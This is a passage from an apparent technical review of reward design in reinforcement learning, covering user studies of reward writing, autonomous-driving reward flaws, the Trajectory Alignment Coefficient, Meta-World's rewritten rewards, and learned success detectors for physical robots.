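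That test is easy to fail, because one better result with any of the three algorithms counts as overfitting. When the researchers averaged over the algorithms, 11 of 24 participants (46%) had overfitted. The test also left out the algorithm settings that participants had chosen. Some may have fitted their reward closely to those settings, while others may have been misled by one lucky or unlucky training run.

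### Rating states when the algorithm adds them up

Booth and colleagues concluded from the recordings that the invalid rewards came mainly from misunderstanding how the algorithm uses rewards. Of the 30 participants, 83% rated how good each state was in itself, and only 30% mentioned that the algorithm adds the rewards up over time.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best, being both is worst, and avoiding thirst matters more than avoiding hunger. The participant therefore chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. These values rank individual moments reasonably, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink forever.

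The sums show why. In the 4 × 4 grid, the walk between opposite corners can take nine steps. Suppose the agent is lucky and reaches the food before it gets thirsty, which happens about 39% of the time (0.9⁹). It then eats for about ten steps before thirst returns, and walks back hungry and thirsty. Ignoring discounting, the totals over these 28 steps are roughly:

| Behaviour | Total reward | Steps without hunger |
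|---|---|---|
| Stay at the water and drink | 28 × 0.3 = 8.4 | 0 |
| Walk to the food, eat, walk back | 9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 − 9 × 1 = 3.7 | 10 |

Even a lucky trip earns less than staying put, and the agent turns back from an unlucky one without eating. The error resembles the one in the naive bonus from the previous section.

Knowing about the problem didn't always prevent it. Another participant said that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water. That participant's reward function still gave 0.5 for this state and failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

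### Autonomous driving

Hungry Thirsty is a toy problem, but published research on self-driving cars has similar faults. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and examined ten of them in detail. Eight of the ten author teams described how they designed their reward, and all eight used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, then changed the weights or the terms until the policy satisfied them.

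Only one of the ten papers fully specified its learning problem by giving the reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end an attempt and the length of a time step. Knox and colleagues had to get the missing details of the other nine from those papers' authors. Anyone reusing those rewards would have had to do the same, which limits how much work later projects can save by building on earlier ones.

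The reviewers also compared two simple outcomes under each reward. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Nine of the rewards contained enough information for the comparison, and seven of them gave the crash a higher return. The remaining two preferred the parked car to a certain crash, but like the rest they would still favour driving over parking at crash rates far above those of drunk teenage drivers. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

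A possible defence of a low collision penalty is that a heavy one can teach a car that still drives badly never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start with a small penalty and raise it to its proper value as the car improves. They do accept some trial and error, both for shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward and for cases where watching the policy changes the designer's mind about what the task is. None of the eight detailed papers with shaped rewards kept the shaping terms separate.

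The review by Knox and colleagues covers only driving, where rewards may be unusually hard to specify because so many people have a stake in the outcome. They suggest that, ideally, different regions and manufacturers might each need their own reward, or that a single reward could take the region and manufacturer as inputs.

### Checking a reward without training on it

Trial and error is slow partly because each trial requires training a policy. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) proposed the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*, a check that needs no training. A person ranks some recorded behaviours from best to worst, and the coefficient measures how well that ranking agrees with a ranking of the same behaviours by their returns under the reward function.

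One example reward for driving gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely on 90% of trips and crashes on 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Behaviour | Expected return | Rank by reward | Rank by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Safe 90% of the time, crash 10% | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Stay parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
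| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

Four behaviours make six pairs. The person and the reward agree on five of them and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. The full formula, a version of Kendall's tau, also handles ties:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

where P is the number of pairs on which they agree, Q is the number on which they disagree, X is the number tied only by the reward and Y is the number tied only by the person. If the behaviours being compared start from the same situation, adding a potential-based term of the kind described in the previous section leaves the coefficient unchanged, provided that attempts have no time limit.

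The researchers tested the coefficient on 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose the better of two rewards for Hungry Thirsty. The participants picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it, and they rated the work as less demanding when they had it. Average completion time fell from about 11 minutes to under 6, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant. These times also exclude ranking the behaviours, which nobody had to do in this study because the researchers generated the "expert" ranking from the true measure of success. They judged the participants' choices by the same measure, so the coefficient was probably more reliable than one based on a real person's opinions.

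Choosing between two finished rewards is also much easier than writing one. A follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), asked 11 other practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. One of the researchers had provided the preferences by comparing 148 pairs of video clips. Six participants saw the coefficient after every change of weights, and five saw only the returns of the clips.

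Policies trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the second group. The reported spread for the second group implies that one participant's reward worked almost perfectly and the other four participants' rewards almost never worked, so the 20% is weak evidence of how a typical designer would do. Participants with the coefficient reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times without it. The reward that comes with Lunar Lander succeeded every time, so participants fell well short of it even with the coefficient and without having to invent the eight terms themselves.

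The researchers then fitted the weights to the 148 comparisons by computer. Agents given the fitted rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents given the rewards of the participants who had used the coefficient. This method replaces tuning with comparisons, which somebody still has to make for each task. In a racing game, the researchers kept most of an existing reward and refitted only two weights to produce aggressive or timid driving. Closely related tasks can evidently share most of a reward, though these tasks also shared a track and a set of cars.

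Other researchers have begun to use the coefficient to evaluate rewards. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) computed it on 500 recorded behaviours to compare rewards built with a language model against known true rewards.

### Changing the algorithm with many tasks

If designers tune each reward to one algorithm, changing the algorithm may force them to revisit every reward. The experiments above suggest this, but none of these researchers tested it on a collection of tasks. In the worst case, a project with 100 tasks that changed its algorithm three times could need 400 rounds of tuning instead of 100. Language models can now automate much of this tuning, as a later section describes, but the rewards they tune could also overfit to one algorithm.

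The worst case is avoidable. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the algorithm learn it. Only the second definition would then need revision when the algorithm changes. Lee and colleagues' cabinet experiment also showed that some algorithms depend less on careful tuning than others. Meta-World's developers have already rewritten its fifty rewards once, and the next section covers how algorithms perform on that benchmark.

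None of these studies measured how design time changes with the number of tasks. The closest evidence is in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), which varied the number of environments a reward had to cover from three to nine. Design time rose with the number of environments. With five environments, people were faster when they designed a separate reward for each than when they designed a single reward for all of them, but with three, seven or nine the difference was not significant. However, the environments were all variations of one task, and a robot that has to open doors as well as fold towels may need quite different reward terms for each.

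Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, describe reward design as still largely restricted to experts. They propose setting the weights of a reward's terms by asking a person which of two invented outcomes is better. In theory, the number of questions is proportional to n log(nR/ε), where n is the number of terms, R is the size of the initial range of weights and ε is the acceptable error. With eight terms, as in Lunar Lander, and an error of 1% of R, that is about 53 questions if the unknown constant is 1. A hundred such tasks would take about 5,300 questions, unless some could share weights, and somebody would still have to choose the terms for each task.

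## Benchmark experiments: fifty simulated tasks with hand-written rewards

Meta-World is a benchmark of fifty simulated tasks for a robot arm at a table, such as opening windows, pushing objects and turning taps. Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019) supplied a dense reward for every task, and the benchmark's developers later replaced all fifty rewards. Other researchers have since trained the same algorithms on both sets of rewards, and their results give some idea of how much multi-task learning depends on reward quality.

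### Fifty tasks in four task sets

Earlier tests of meta-reinforcement learning mostly used variations of a single task, such as running in different directions. Yu and colleagues objected that a robot trained on such a narrow range is very unlikely to learn quickly to open a door if it has never encountered one. Their fifty tasks differ in kind but share the same arm, table and controls. An action is four numbers, three to move the gripper and one to open or close its fingers. Object and goal positions also vary within each task, because otherwise a policy could memorise that anything in a certain place is a door.

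The policy receives 39 numbers at each step. Eighteen describe the gripper and up to two objects, another 18 give the same measurements from the previous step, and three give the position of the goal.

| Task set | Training tasks | Tasks used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| MT10 | 10 | The same 10 |
| MT50 | 50 | The same 50 |
| ML10 | 10 | 5 new ones |
| ML45 | 45 | 5 new ones |

The policy receives the task and the goal position as input in the multi-task sets, MT10 and MT50, but has to infer them by trial and error in the meta-learning sets, ML10 and ML45. The score is always the success rate. Each task has its own success test, usually whether the object is within a small distance of its goal, so researchers can compare policies trained on different rewards.

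Yu and colleagues designed the rewards so that existing algorithms could learn each task on its own, but the same algorithms struggled to learn even ten tasks at once. The first set of rewards turned out to have serious faults, so the rewards may have been part of the obstacle even though the tasks could be learned separately.

### One template for fifty rewards

*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the developers wrote the original rewards, known as V1. They began with one reward for picking up an object and placing it somewhere else. It guided the gripper to a point above the object, down to grasp it, up to a height that cleared any walls, across to the goal and down again. The developers modified this reward for each of the other tasks, mostly by removing steps. For example, the reward for reaching a point kept only the term for approaching a target.

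This must have saved work, but the rewards worked reasonably well for only some of the tasks. For others, no amount of optimisation on the V1 reward would produce a policy with a high success rate.

McLean and colleagues don't explain the individual failures, but the design suggests two possible causes. Removing steps from a pick-and-place sequence can't produce a different movement, which a tap or a lever may need. The original reward also depended on whether the gripper had already closed on the object, which makes it non-Markov. The policy's input of 39 numbers goes back only one step, so it doesn't always show which stage the reward has reached.

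### The rewrite

The second set of rewards, V2, consists of fifty mostly unique functions. The developers had four aims:

1. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, should reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps.
2. The reward should not impose movements that the task itself doesn't require, such as lifting the arm to avoid an obstacle.
3. Rewards should have similar sizes across tasks.
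4. Rewards should be Markov.

They found it difficult to achieve the first three together. For instance, more guidance tends to make a task easier to learn but also to prescribe a particular way of doing it. In the end, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks. Even if it had never succeeded on the other five, its average would have been about 81%.

Each V2 reward combines several conditions, such as "the gripper is near the handle". A condition has a value between 0 and 1, and equals 1 when it is fully met. To require two conditions at once, the developers combined their values a and b with the *Hamacher product*:

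ab / (a + b − ab)

The reward for opening a window is ten times one such product of two values. The first value measures how close the gripper is to the window's handle, and the second measures how close the handle is to its position when the window is open. If both values are 0.5, the product is 0.25 / (0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25) = 0.33, and the reward is 3.3. The table compares this product with ordinary multiplication for some invented values.

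| Gripper near handle (a) | Window near open (b) | Reward with ordinary multiplication, 10ab | Reward with the Hamacher product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |

When the gripper is far away and the window is shut, the Hamacher product gives about five times as much reward as multiplication, so an untrained policy gets a clearer signal. When one condition is fully met, the product equals the other value, so the reward depends only on what remains to be done. An average of the two values would work poorly because it would give 5 points a step for holding the gripper at the handle of a shut window (second row).

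Under the V2 reward, waiting at the handle also earns less than opening the window, provided the attempt continues after the window opens. In an attempt of 100 steps, waiting earns about 1 a step, or 100 in total. A policy that opens the window after 40 steps earns 10 on each of the remaining 60, or 600.

When PPO did badly on a task, the developers added conditions to that task's reward until PPO did well enough. In principle, this could have overfitted the rewards to PPO, in the sense Booth and colleagues describe. Testing all fifty rewards once, at 20 million steps each, takes a billion simulated steps. Nobody has reported how many hours of human work the revisions took.

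Meta-World offers mixed evidence on whether later rewards take less work to write than earlier ones. Adapting a single template did not work well enough for some tasks, so most tasks ended up with their own reward function. But the fifty functions share many building blocks, which the developers say kept the rewards similar in structure and size. The fiftieth reward was probably easier to write than the first, though by an unknown amount.

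### The same algorithms with both sets of rewards

The V2 rewards overwrote the V1 rewards without clear documentation, and later papers compared results from the two versions as if the tasks were the same. McLean and colleagues restored both versions and retrained several multi-task algorithms on each.

Three of these algorithms use special network designs. Soft Modularization combines the parts of a shared network differently for each task. PaCo gives each task its own parameters alongside a shared set. MOORE forces several shared representations to differ from one another and mixes them for each task. The table gives success rates in percent.

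| Algorithm | MT10, V1 | MT10, V2 | MT50, V1 | MT50, V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 71.4 | 84.9 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 26.2 | 73.6 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 61.4 | 83.2 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

All three algorithms did better with the V2 rewards on both task sets. The developers had used PPO for tuning, but these algorithms build on SAC, which learns quite differently, so the benefits of the rewrite were not limited to PPO.

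The reward version can also change which algorithm appears to be better. Published results for Soft Modularization came from V1 and those for MOORE from V2. In the retrained results on MT10, MOORE with V2 leads Soft Modularization with V1 by about 12 points (83.2 against 71.4). When both use V2, Soft Modularization is slightly ahead, so the apparent progress in algorithms seems to have come from reward design. PCGrad, an algorithm that adjusts the gradients of tasks that conflict, had published success rates of 90% on MT10 and 70% on MT50, but McLean and colleagues obtained 70.5% and 45.8% with V1. They think the original experiments probably used a version of Meta-World that no longer exists.

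McLean and colleagues also write that V1's disadvantage grows with the number of tasks, but their table doesn't support this. Between MT10 and MT50, the gap between V1 and V2 shrinks from 13.5 points to 5.2 for Soft Modularization, from 47.4 to 39.8 for PaCo, and from 21.8 to 4.1 for MOORE. As a share of the V2 score, the loss grows only for PaCo, from 64% to 68%. The paper's appendix gives a different V2 figure for MOORE on MT50, 72.0 instead of 65.3, but even with that figure the gap would be 10.8 points, about half the gap on MT10. They base the claim on learning curves that also include PCGrad and a simpler algorithm, MTMHSAC, so it may still be true of those two.

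Even with the better V2 rewards, success rates fell by 15 to 19 points between MT10 and MT50 (or 11 for MOORE, using the appendix figure). They also remained well below the 81% or more that PPO averaged when it learned each task separately. That comparison is loose, since PPO is a different algorithm and had 20 million steps for every task, but it suggests that something besides the learnability of individual rewards limited the shared policies.

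### Why the size of a reward matters

In V1, the reward for picking up and placing an object starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 on success. In V2, it runs from 0 to 10. Multiplying the reward by 120 would not change the best policy for this task alone, but the scale matters when several tasks share a network.

SAC and similar algorithms train a *value network* to predict the return from each state and action, usually by reducing its squared error. Suppose the network's predictions are 10% too low on two tasks, one with a reward of 1,200 a step and the other with a reward of 10. The errors per step are 120 and 1, so the squared errors are 14,400 and 1. Training will mostly correct the predictions for the first task. The first task also accounts for most of the average return across the two tasks.

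McLean and colleagues think this is why V2 works better. They found that the value network's error was much lower with V2 and success rates were higher. But the lower error is weak evidence, because dividing every reward by 120 reduces squared errors by a factor of 14,400 even if the predictions are no more accurate in relative terms. V2 changed the content of the rewards as well as their size, so separating the two effects would require rescaling the V1 rewards without otherwise changing them.

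Later work shows that the best reward size depends on the learner. The V2 developers found that a maximum reward of 10 worked significantly better than a maximum of 1. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that another benchmark, MTBench, multiplied Meta-World's dense rewards by 0.01 to improve multi-task learning. The paper restored the original size because its value networks did not need the reduction.

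PopArt, which Hessel and colleagues applied to multi-task learning in 2019, makes the adjustment automatically. It keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns for each task, and trains the value network to predict

(return − μ) / σ

A return one standard deviation above average then equals 1 in every task. As the policy improves, μ and σ change, which would normally disturb what the network has learned. PopArt prevents this by adjusting the network's last layer at the same time. Suppose μ is 100, σ is 50 and the network's output is 2, which represents a return of 200. If μ rises to 120 and σ to 80, PopArt changes the last layer so that the output becomes (200 − 120) / 80 = 1, which still represents 200.

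Other algorithms avoid the problem by treating prediction as classification. The value network assigns probabilities to a fixed set of ranges for the return. Its error depends on the probability it gave to the correct range, so the error doesn't grow with the size of the return. With either method, people who write rewards for many tasks can match the sizes of those rewards less carefully, but they still have to fix any reward that leads to the wrong behaviour.

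### Meta-learning results

McLean and colleagues tested two meta-learning algorithms, MAML and RL², on ML10 and ML45. MAML trains initial network weights from which a small amount of further training is enough to learn a new task. RL² gives the policy a record of its previous states, actions and rewards, which it uses to adapt. Each policy had ten attempts at an unfamiliar task before the researchers measured its success.

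RL² did much worse with V1 than with V2, while MAML showed no statistically significant difference. McLean and colleagues suggest that this is because RL² receives the raw rewards as inputs, and a value near 1,200 is hard for a network to handle alongside positions and joint movements. In MAML, rewards affect only the training updates. To judge whether an action did better than expected, their version of MAML subtracts the reward predicted by a simple linear formula, which it refits to the latest data each time. This keeps the updates a reasonable size at any reward scale.

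With V2 rewards, RL² did about as well as MAML, but both had only modest success on new tasks. MAML also did about equally well after training on 10, 25 or 45 tasks, even though more training tasks should help a robot learn new ones. This result is not conclusive, because the sets don't all use the same test tasks. McLean and colleagues argue that even 45 kinds of task are relatively few, and that future benchmarks need a wider and more gradual range.

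The held-out tasks remain difficult. The method in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* tries to infer a task from the rewards it observes, and it failed on all five test tasks of ML45. The researchers instead tested it on reaching for a hidden target in all fifty environments. A single reward was enough for this:

10 · max(0, 1 − d/1.2), or 20 if d is less than 5 cm

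where d is the distance in metres from gripper to target. The reward is 5 at 60 cm and 9.5 at 6 cm, then jumps to 20. One formula works everywhere because reaching doesn't depend on what the other objects in the environment do.

### Larger suites mostly reuse old rewards

Joshi, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks*, moved Meta-World to a faster simulator to create MTBench. They chose Meta-World partly for its well-designed rewards, but they also replaced the robot arm with a different model and had to retune each task's reward to make sure the task was solvable. They do not report how long this took. Even good rewards may therefore need retuning when the robot changes.

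The largest of these experiments used 200 tasks. In *Learning Massively Multitask World Models for Continuous Control*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2025) assembled a benchmark called MMBench from robot manipulation, walking, navigation, classic control problems and video games. They took 159 tasks from earlier work, mostly keeping the existing rewards. The other 41 were new tasks or variants, including 19 small arcade games they programmed themselves. They also wrote dense rewards for some navigation tasks from a suite not designed for this kind of training.

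Some parts of the specification needed little work for each task. Where a task had no standard discount factor, Hansen and colleagues calculated one from the length of an attempt, which gives 0.95 for 100 steps and 0.99 for 500. But they wrote a language instruction by hand for each of the 200 tasks, because the policy's observations don't always identify the task.

Other researchers have combined existing suites to get large numbers of tasks. *Mastering Massive Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning via Mixture-of-Expert Decision Transformer* (2025) pooled 160 tasks from three suites, including Meta-World, to study the effect of the number of tasks. Hansen and Wang describe models trained on a 427-hour dataset covering 210 tasks in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*. Meta-World has also become a common test for rewards written by language models, which a later section covers.

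Reusing rewards saves researchers effort, because one person's work can support dozens of papers. We can infer little from this about the effort required of a company that wants a robot to do 200 tasks for which nobody has written rewards.

### What limited performance on 200 tasks

Hansen and colleagues trained a single policy, Newt, on all 200 tasks and a separate policy for each task. Both approaches used the same rewards, so the difference in scores shows how much performance is lost by sharing one policy. Scores run from 0 to 1, although 1 is not achievable on every task.

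| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | One shared policy, 100 million steps in total | Separate policies, 100 million steps in total | Separate policies, 1 billion steps in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World | 49 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| ManiSkill3 (mostly manipulation) | 36 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Box2D (simple walking and landing) | 8 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Atari games | 27 | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
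| All ten groups | 200 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

With the same total experience, the separate policies scored 0.65 and the shared policy, Newt, scored 0.44. Ten times as much training raised the separate policies to 0.80, so the rewards were good enough for much better results than Newt's. Hansen and colleagues suggest that Newt did badly on groups such as Atari because the games have little in common.

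Newt fell behind the separate policies even though, unlike them, it learned partly from 4,020 demonstrations. Hansen and colleagues included the demonstrations because they considered it infeasible to explore so many complex tasks from scratch. The demonstrations came from the separate policies, which took an estimated 1,300 GPU hours to train. Those policies had learned from the rewards, so using their demonstrations did not remove the need for rewards.

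Training on many tasks made new ones faster to learn. On 20 unfamiliar tasks, Newt averaged 0.87 after 100,000 further steps on each task, compared with 0.48 for a policy trained from scratch. This agrees with the theorems on shared experience, but Newt still needed a reward function for each of the 20 tasks.

Several factors other than rewards could explain the shared policy's weaker performance, including network capacity. Each of the 200 separate policies had its own network, while Newt used one network for all the tasks. McLean and colleagues give a similar explanation for MTMHSAC, whose success rate fell as the number of tasks rose from 10 to 25 to 50. But their 25-task set deliberately combined 12 tasks that an MT50 policy had solved with 13 that it hadn't, so the task sets differ in difficulty as well as size. Hansen and colleagues found that larger networks improved performance on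 200 tasks, but only up to a certain size.

The training method matters too. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that larger networks are not enough unless they also learn useful representations of their inputs. They used MR.Q, an algorithm that learns to predict the result of each action and the reward that will follow. On the same MMBench tasks, with a budget of 10 million steps, MR.Q matched or beat Newt in all ten groups. So some of Newt's shortfall came from its algorithm, and using a different one reduced the shortfall without changing the rewards.

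In MTBench, Joshi and colleagues traced most of the difficulty of multi-task learning to the value network, where conflicts between tasks were most severe. This network is also the most sensitive to the size of rewards, so it may be hard to tell badly matched rewards from optimisation problems.

Sparse feedback remained a problem in some of the other tasks, even with many tasks to train on. A four-legged robot had to cross 20 types of obstacle course, with rewards mainly for moving towards the next waypoint. Training on all the courses together did not solve the exploration problem. Progress depended on a *curriculum*, in which the robot started on the easiest version of each course and moved to a harder one after completing at least 80% of the current one. Somebody had to define what made each course harder, which is another form of task specification.

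### The simulator measures everything

All these experiments test whether algorithms can learn from a reward, almost always without testing whether a robot could observe it. Meta-World's window reward needs the exact positions of the gripper and the handle at every step. The simulator supplies them to both the reward function and the policy. To get them, a physical robot would need extra sensors or a vision system, possibly a new one for each kind of object.

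This limit also applies to experiments with simulated cameras. Hansen and colleagues gave Newt images in addition to its usual measurements, which raised its average score only from 0.438 to 0.442, although its score on Meta-World rose by 0.07. Obando-Ceron and colleagues also trained policies from images. In both cases the policy received camera images, but its reward still came from the simulator's record of where everything was.

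## Robot case studies: judging success in the physical world

A physical robot's attempts come without a simulator's record, so somebody or something has to judge each result. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) names three possible judges: a person, a hand-written check or a learned reward model. Researchers have used all three, which differ in how much work each new task adds.

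### Sensors that serve one task

Ibarz and colleagues avoided the problem in most of their own projects. For door opening, they used the orientation sensor mentioned earlier. To train a four-legged robot to walk, they measured its speed with motion capture. In a grasping project, they read the position of the gripper's fingers and compared camera images with and without the grasped object. Fingers that stop before closing completely probably have something between them, and if an object has disappeared from the bin, the robot is probably holding it.

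Each of these checks relies on a specific feature of its task. A door turns on a hinge, so one angle describes its position. A walking robot moves as a single body, which a tracking system can follow. A successful grasp removes an object from the bin. None of these checks would work for folding a towel. No single angle describes a towel's shape, its position doesn't show how it is creased, and it stays in view whether the robot folds it or crumples it.

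Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, gives further examples, such as thermal cameras that track liquids, and argues that needing new instruments for every new task is a significant bottleneck. This need also keeps robots out of places that lack the instruments.

Ibarz and colleagues also describe a method that needs no reward during training. The robot learns to predict what its camera will record after each action. A person then supplies an image of the goal, or marks an object and the place where it should go, and the robot searches for actions whose predicted result matches that goal. One such model could fold shorts and cover an object with a towel. But the search sometimes chose actions that scored well because of errors in the predictions or in the measure of similarity to the goal. Ibarz and colleagues conclude that none of these workarounds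 necessarily extends to every task a robot might learn.

### Examples of success instead of a formula

People can often recognise success without being able to write a formula for it. They can collect images of success and failure, train a classifier to tell them apart, and use its estimated probability of success as the reward. If the classifier outputs 0.9 for the current camera image, the robot receives a reward of 0.9.

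Singh describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot found a peculiar arm position for which the classifier output 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. None of the failure images had shown the arm in that position. To prevent this, the user would have had to supply failure images covering everything the robot might do.

VICE (variational inverse control with events) collects the failure images automatically. The policy first trains with the classifier's output as its reward. The classifier then retrains, with the user's images as examples of success and the policy's images as examples of failure. These two steps alternate until the classifier can no longer distinguish the two sets. A misleading arm position stops earning a high reward soon after images of it enter the failure set.

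Once the robot starts to succeed, images of real successes also enter the failure set. If both sets are the same size and their images no longer differ, the optimal classifier outputs 0.5 for all of them. This causes little trouble as long as images of real failures score lower.

VICE doesn't require the user to supply examples of failure, but it needs thousands of images of success. Its successor adds *active queries* (RAQ, for reinforcement learning with active goal queries), in which the user occasionally labels an image from the robot's own practice as success or failure. The combined method needed about 80 images at the start, 25 to 75 labels and one to four hours of robot time per task. Pushing a mug onto a coaster took 25 labels and slightly over an hour. Putting a book into a shelf and draping a cloth over a box each took fewer than 75 labels and less than four hours.

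Images helped in the cloth task, where a robot given a hand-written reward for moving its gripper towards the goal position moved in a straight line and failed to drape the cloth. The bookshelf had several empty slots, and using any of them counted as success, which a single goal image could not have expressed. The robot usually chose the nearest slot.

At 80 images and 50 answers per task, a hundred tasks would take 8,000 images, 5,000 answers and 100 to 400 hours of robot time. These totals are modest, but they grow in proportion to the number of tasks because VICE trains a new classifier and policy for each one.

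In 2019, Cabi and colleagues used *reward sketching* to collect more detailed feedback than a yes or no. A person watches a recorded attempt and draws a curve that rises as the robot gets closer to success and falls as it gets further away. A network learns to predict these curves and can then assign a reward to every step of the laboratory's stored recordings, including those of other tasks. This removes the need to write a reward formula, but people must still sketch rewards for each new task. Ibarz and colleagues warn that learned rewards may require large amounts of annotation, and that policies can exploit these rewards even while people keep correcting them.

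### Twelve tasks and one success detector

In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) trained a single success detector for twelve tasks. Seven robot arms at Google learned to lift any object from a bin and to lift seven specific kinds of object, such as a carrot or a sausage. They also learned to place objects anywhere on a divided plate or in a given one of its three sections. The policy was also a single network, and both networks received the task as an input.

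At the end of each attempt, the detector processed images from three cameras and estimated whether the robot had succeeded. The reward was 1 or 0. Two of the cameras served only the detector, because even people often could not judge success from a single view.

To introduce a new task, a person spent about 30 minutes filming pairs of short videos. In each pair, one video showed only success, such as an object on a plate, and the other showed only failure. The failures included near misses, such as an object next to the plate. Between pairs, the person changed the lighting, the objects and the background so that the detector could not rely on irrelevant features, such as the person's hands. For some tasks, the researchers could instead label old attempts that had succeeded by chance.

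This was enough for a first version of the detector. As the robots practised, they reached states for which the detector was inaccurate, so people labelled images of those states and retrained it. The final set had about 5,000 labelled images per task, or about 60,000 in all. People labelled only some of these by hand, since an image of a lifted carrot is automatically a failure for "lift the banana" and a success for "lift anything". If each label took two seconds (an invented figure), labelling all 60,000 by hand would take about 33 hours, not counting filming or searching for the detector's mistakes.

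Kalashnikov and colleagues tested the detector on images from a robot whose data they had not used to train it. It missed between 0% and 10% of successes, depending on the task, and classified at most 2% of failures as successes. Even a low rate of false successes matters when real successes are rare. For lifting a bottle, the test images showed 430 successes and 6,042 failures. At the published rates of 5% of successes missed and 1% of failures misclassified, the detector would report about 408 real successes and 60 false ones, so about one reward in eight would be for a failure. (The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, so the true share could be from 7% to 18%.) The trained policy still lifted the bottle in 69% of attempts.

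People also had to be able to judge every task from the final images alone. Lifting and placing meet this condition, but stirring a pot or opening and then closing a door does not, because the scene may look the same whether or not the robot did anything.

### One attempt, several rewards

A success detector can also score old attempts at other tasks, so one recording can help train a robot on several tasks. For example, if a robot tries to lift any object and picks up a sausage, the attempt counts as a success at lifting the sausage and a failure at lifting the carrot.

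The robots tried specifically to lift the sausage 5,400 times and succeeded 800 times. Attempts at lifting any object included another 11,200 successful sausage lifts and about 740,000 failures. Kalashnikov and colleagues trained one policy only on sausage lifting, using all 12,000 successes and the 4,600 failures from the dedicated attempts. That policy succeeded 3% of the time. The twelve-task policy, which used the same successes plus the failures from other tasks, succeeded 39% of the time.

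They attribute much of the improvement to the extra failures. In many of these, the robot had successfully lifted the wrong object, which gave the policy examples of objects that are not sausages. But the twelve-task policy also learned eleven other tasks with the same network, which can also help. In a separate comparison on identical data, training on twelve tasks instead of two raised the success rate from 82% to 89% for lifting any object and from 63% to 85% for placing one anywhere on the plate.

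Sharing every attempt with every task made the results worse. The table gives average success rates in percent over the twelve tasks. "Balancing" means giving each task an equal share of the training data and keeping the ratio of successes to failures constant within each task.

| How tasks shared attempts | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 32 | 55 |
| All twelve tasks shared everything | 21 | 35 |
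| Lifting tasks shared with each other, and so did placing tasks | 46 | 58 |

The recordings included about 758,000 attempts at lifting and 43,000 at placing. If all tasks share all their attempts, about 95% of the data for a placing task consists of lifting attempts, nearly all of which count as failures at placing. The policy learns little about placing from them, and they reduce the share of more informative failures, such as an object dropped just beside the right section. With balancing, success at placing an object in the bottom section of the plate was 57% without sharing, 2% with full sharing and 87% when only placing tasks shared attempts.

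The researchers decided by hand which tasks belonged together, so the sharing rule also had to be specified. Once the data were balanced, sharing raised the average success rate only from 55% to 58%. That difference could easily be chance, since each figure comes from 1,200 attempts. For the six tasks with the least data, the increase was larger, from 42% to 50%.

### Adding a thirteenth and fourteenth task

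Kalashnikov and colleagues then added two tasks that differed from the first twelve: lifting a cloth and covering an object with it. None of the old attempts counted as a success at either, so rescoring them was not enough. The team trained the detector on the new tasks and used the existing policies for lifting and placing any object to collect first attempts. They then continued training the policy on all fourteen tasks.

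| Training | Lifting the cloth | Covering an object |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks only, after 11,000 and 3,000 attempts | 33% | 5% |
| All fourteen tasks, same new attempts | 70% | 44% |
| All fourteen tasks, after 10,000 and 6,000 further attempts | 92% | 79% |

The first batch of attempts took less than a day on seven robots. The earlier tasks clearly reduced the robot time needed for the new ones, which is consistent with the theorems on shared exploration. Kalashnikov and colleagues do not report how many images they labelled for the new tasks or how long that took. The shared detector may have saved some labelling, but a cloth looks so different from toy food that most of the examples probably had to be new.

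### People, programs and models as judges

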